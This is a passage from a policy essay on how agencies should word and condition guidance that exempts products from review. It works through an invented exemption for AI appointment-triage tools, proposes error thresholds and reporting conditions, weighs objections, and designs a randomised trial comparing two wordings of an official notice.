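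ACUS advises against requiring written comments on all policy statements. An agency with few staff might leave documents in draft for years, or become so comfortable with guidance that it stops writing binding rules. Instead, agencies should consider how much a document would affect people, including whether it makes regulation less strict in practice. That fits Parrillo's argument for public comment on deregulatory guidance.

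The agency should also publish the evidence behind its decision. In 2020 the FDA gave reasons for exempting antibody tests but cited no data on the accuracy of the tests people would buy. An appendix listing the studies, the products they covered and the known failures would have made it clear that these data were missing. Preparing one takes time, which is a serious drawback in an emergency.

Finally, an agency should plan how to evaluate the guidance before issuing it, because it can't collect baseline data afterwards. ACUS suggests comparing companies, places or periods under different rules, and using randomised trials where appropriate. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2004 suspended a restriction on short selling for some shares and later rescinded the restriction. Randomly exempting medical products from review would be harder to defend, because some patients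 would get less protection than others. The FDA could instead compare products that become exempt at different times.

### A worked specimen

Suppose an agency wants to exempt AI tools that read patients' written requests for a clinic appointment and suggest to a nurse how soon each patient should be seen. This invented paragraph resembles much real guidance:

> AI tools that sort appointment requests are a low-risk technology. After careful consideration, the Agency does not intend to enforce premarket review requirements for tools that meet recognised standards and keep a clinician in the loop. Developers remain responsible for safety. This guidance is not binding.

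A clinic could easily read this as approval, although the agency may never have seen any of the tools.

| Original wording | What a clinic might conclude | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "a low-risk technology" | This tool is unlikely to hurt anyone | "The Agency has not found that these tools are low risk. A tool that marks an urgent request as routine could delay treatment for a serious illness." |
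| "After careful consideration" | The agency tested the tools | "The Agency has not tested or reviewed any tool. It read nine published studies, listed in the appendix, which cover four tools." |
| "does not intend to enforce premarket review requirements" | Review was unnecessary | "The law still requires premarket review. The Agency does not intend to enforce this requirement before 31 December 2029, because it needs its reviewers for other products." |
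| "meet recognised standards" | Somebody checked the tool against a standard | "Developers publish their own test results. The Agency does not check them before a tool goes on sale." |
| "keep a clinician in the loop" | A nurse will catch any errors | "A nurse who sees one suggestion at a time may not notice how often a tool is wrong." |
| "Developers remain responsible for safety" | The clinic doesn't need to check | "Before buying a tool, a clinic should decide whether the developer's evidence is good enough for its own patients." |
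| "This guidance is not binding" | Nothing about safety | Keep the sentence and add: "Following this policy does not show that a tool is safe." |

The original also has no conditions that anyone could check. The new version would add some:

> This policy applies to a developer that:
>
> 1. notifies the Agency before the first sale;
> 2. publishes on the Agency's list a study of at least 300 urgent and 300 routine requests, from clinics that did not help develop the tool, in which the tool marked no more than 8 in every 300 urgent requests as routine and no more than a quarter of the routine requests as urgent;
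> 3. reports serious errors within ten days and, every three months, the number of requests handled;
> 4. describes the tool's official status only with the words "The Agency has not reviewed this tool."
>
> The Agency intends to resume enforcement against a tool if its developer stops doing these things, or if an independent study finds that the tool marks more than 5% of urgent requests as routine. Developers can propose other ways to provide the same evidence. The Agency will announce by 31 December 2028 whether it intends to extend this policy.

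With 300 urgent requests, a tool that misses 5% of them has about a 3% chance of passing, while a tool that misses 2% has an 85% chance. The limit on false alarms is needed because a tool that marked every request as urgent would miss none of the urgent ones but would be useless. A real agency would need to base these limits on how often nurses make the same mistakes without the tool, and a comment period could provide that kind of evidence.

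The new version is several times longer, and a busy clinic manager may read only the beginning. The agency should therefore open with the sentence saying it has not tested or reviewed any tool, and repeat that sentence beside every product on the list.

### Objections to adding conditions

Conditions might turn the guidance into a rule that needs notice and comment. A court could treat a limit of 8 errors in 300 as such a rule if the agency binds itself to it, as happened with the contamination levels in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*. The specimen reduces this risk by stating only what the agency intends to do and by letting developers propose alternatives. If a developer stops reporting errors, the agency would enforce the existing legal requirement for review, not the reporting condition. This approach works only if officials actually consider alternatives. An agency that wants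 fixed conditions should write a binding rule. ACUS also suggests revising a regulation once an agency has approved many similar exemptions from it.

Small companies may struggle to pay for the study and the reports. Morgan Lewis warns that even taking part in a pilot can use a lot of resources. But the exemption replaces a review, and testing 600 stored requests should cost far less than a typical medical device application. The agency could reduce the cost further by supplying a shared set of test requests, provided it keeps them secret so that developers can't train their tools on them. For products that never needed review, the conditions would be a new burden, and the agency would need a separate legal basis to impose them.

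Companies might also complain that conditions take away the clarity they wanted, but whether they do depends on how the agency writes them. A developer can find out before launch whether its tool missed more than 8 of 300 urgent requests, but it can't be sure whether officials will agree that an answer was "clinically appropriate". The triggers leave more doubt, because a developer can't predict what a later study will find. Some of that doubt is unavoidable if the agency is to act on new evidence.

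The most serious objection is that nobody will enforce the conditions. A company could then advertise that it meets them, and buyers would have a new reason to assume that someone had checked. NHTSA's unevaluated self-assessments had this weakness. An agency should therefore set only as many conditions as it can check, though it doesn't have to check every product. If 20 of 200 listed products break the conditions and the agency inspects 20 at random, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one. It should publish how many it inspected and what it found. An agency that can't do this would do better to drop the conditions and say clearly that it has checked nothing.

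### Which choices researchers have tested

Few of these choices have direct evidence behind them, and none of that evidence comes from people buying AI products under guidance.

| Design choice | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Explaining what an official status means | Randomised experiments with consumers, about drugs |
| Publishing specific criteria | Stern's comparison of heart devices, all of which still went through review |
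| Setting a deadline to apply for review | The contrast between diagnostic and antibody tests in 2020, which also differed in insurance coverage |
| Requiring incident reports | NHTSA's investigations and recalls, with no comparison group |
| Prior public comment | Arguments about procedure; no test of its effect on implied approval |
| Naming who checks the evidence, banning endorsement claims, expiry dates and triggers | Analogy with other laws and past failures |

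The wording choices would be the cheapest to test, because an agency can change a sentence without changing any company's legal position.

### A trial of two wordings

Researchers could recruit people who buy software for clinics, one from each organisation, and randomly assign each person one of two official notices. The first would carry the usual statement that the guidance is not binding. The second would add that the agency has not reviewed any tool and that the clinic should judge the evidence itself. Both notices would be true, so the experiment would not mislead anyone.

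Each buyer would then assess two tools in random order. One would have a strong study from outside clinics, and the other a small study from the developer's own clinic. Buyers would decide whether to purchase each tool, reject it or ask for more evidence. Only after that would they say what they thought the agency had done. A good notice should make them less willing to buy the poorly tested tool without putting them off the well-tested one.

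If half of buyers would choose the poorly tested tool after reading the usual notice, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. Showing that the notice affects one tool more than the other could take a larger sample.

A second stage could track real purchases. The agency would randomly assign each clinic one of the notices, giving clinics with the same owner the same notice because their staff talk to each other. It would then record who opened the developer's study and who bought a tool within a year. Purchases are rare, so this stage would need many more clinics. Detecting a drop from 10% to 7% in the share that buy would take about 1,350 clinics per notice, and more if many clinics share an owner.

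The fairness problems that ACUS raises about randomised regulation would be small here, because every company would face the same rules. The Paperwork Reduction Act can restrict an agency's surveys of ten or more people or organisations, so the agency would need to plan the trial with OMB. University researchers could run the first stage independently.

The trial could also show that clearer wording doesn't protect patients. Buyers who read the second notice might know that nobody reviewed the tools but choose the poorly tested one just as often. The agency would then have to rely on minimum performance thresholds or keep the product under review.
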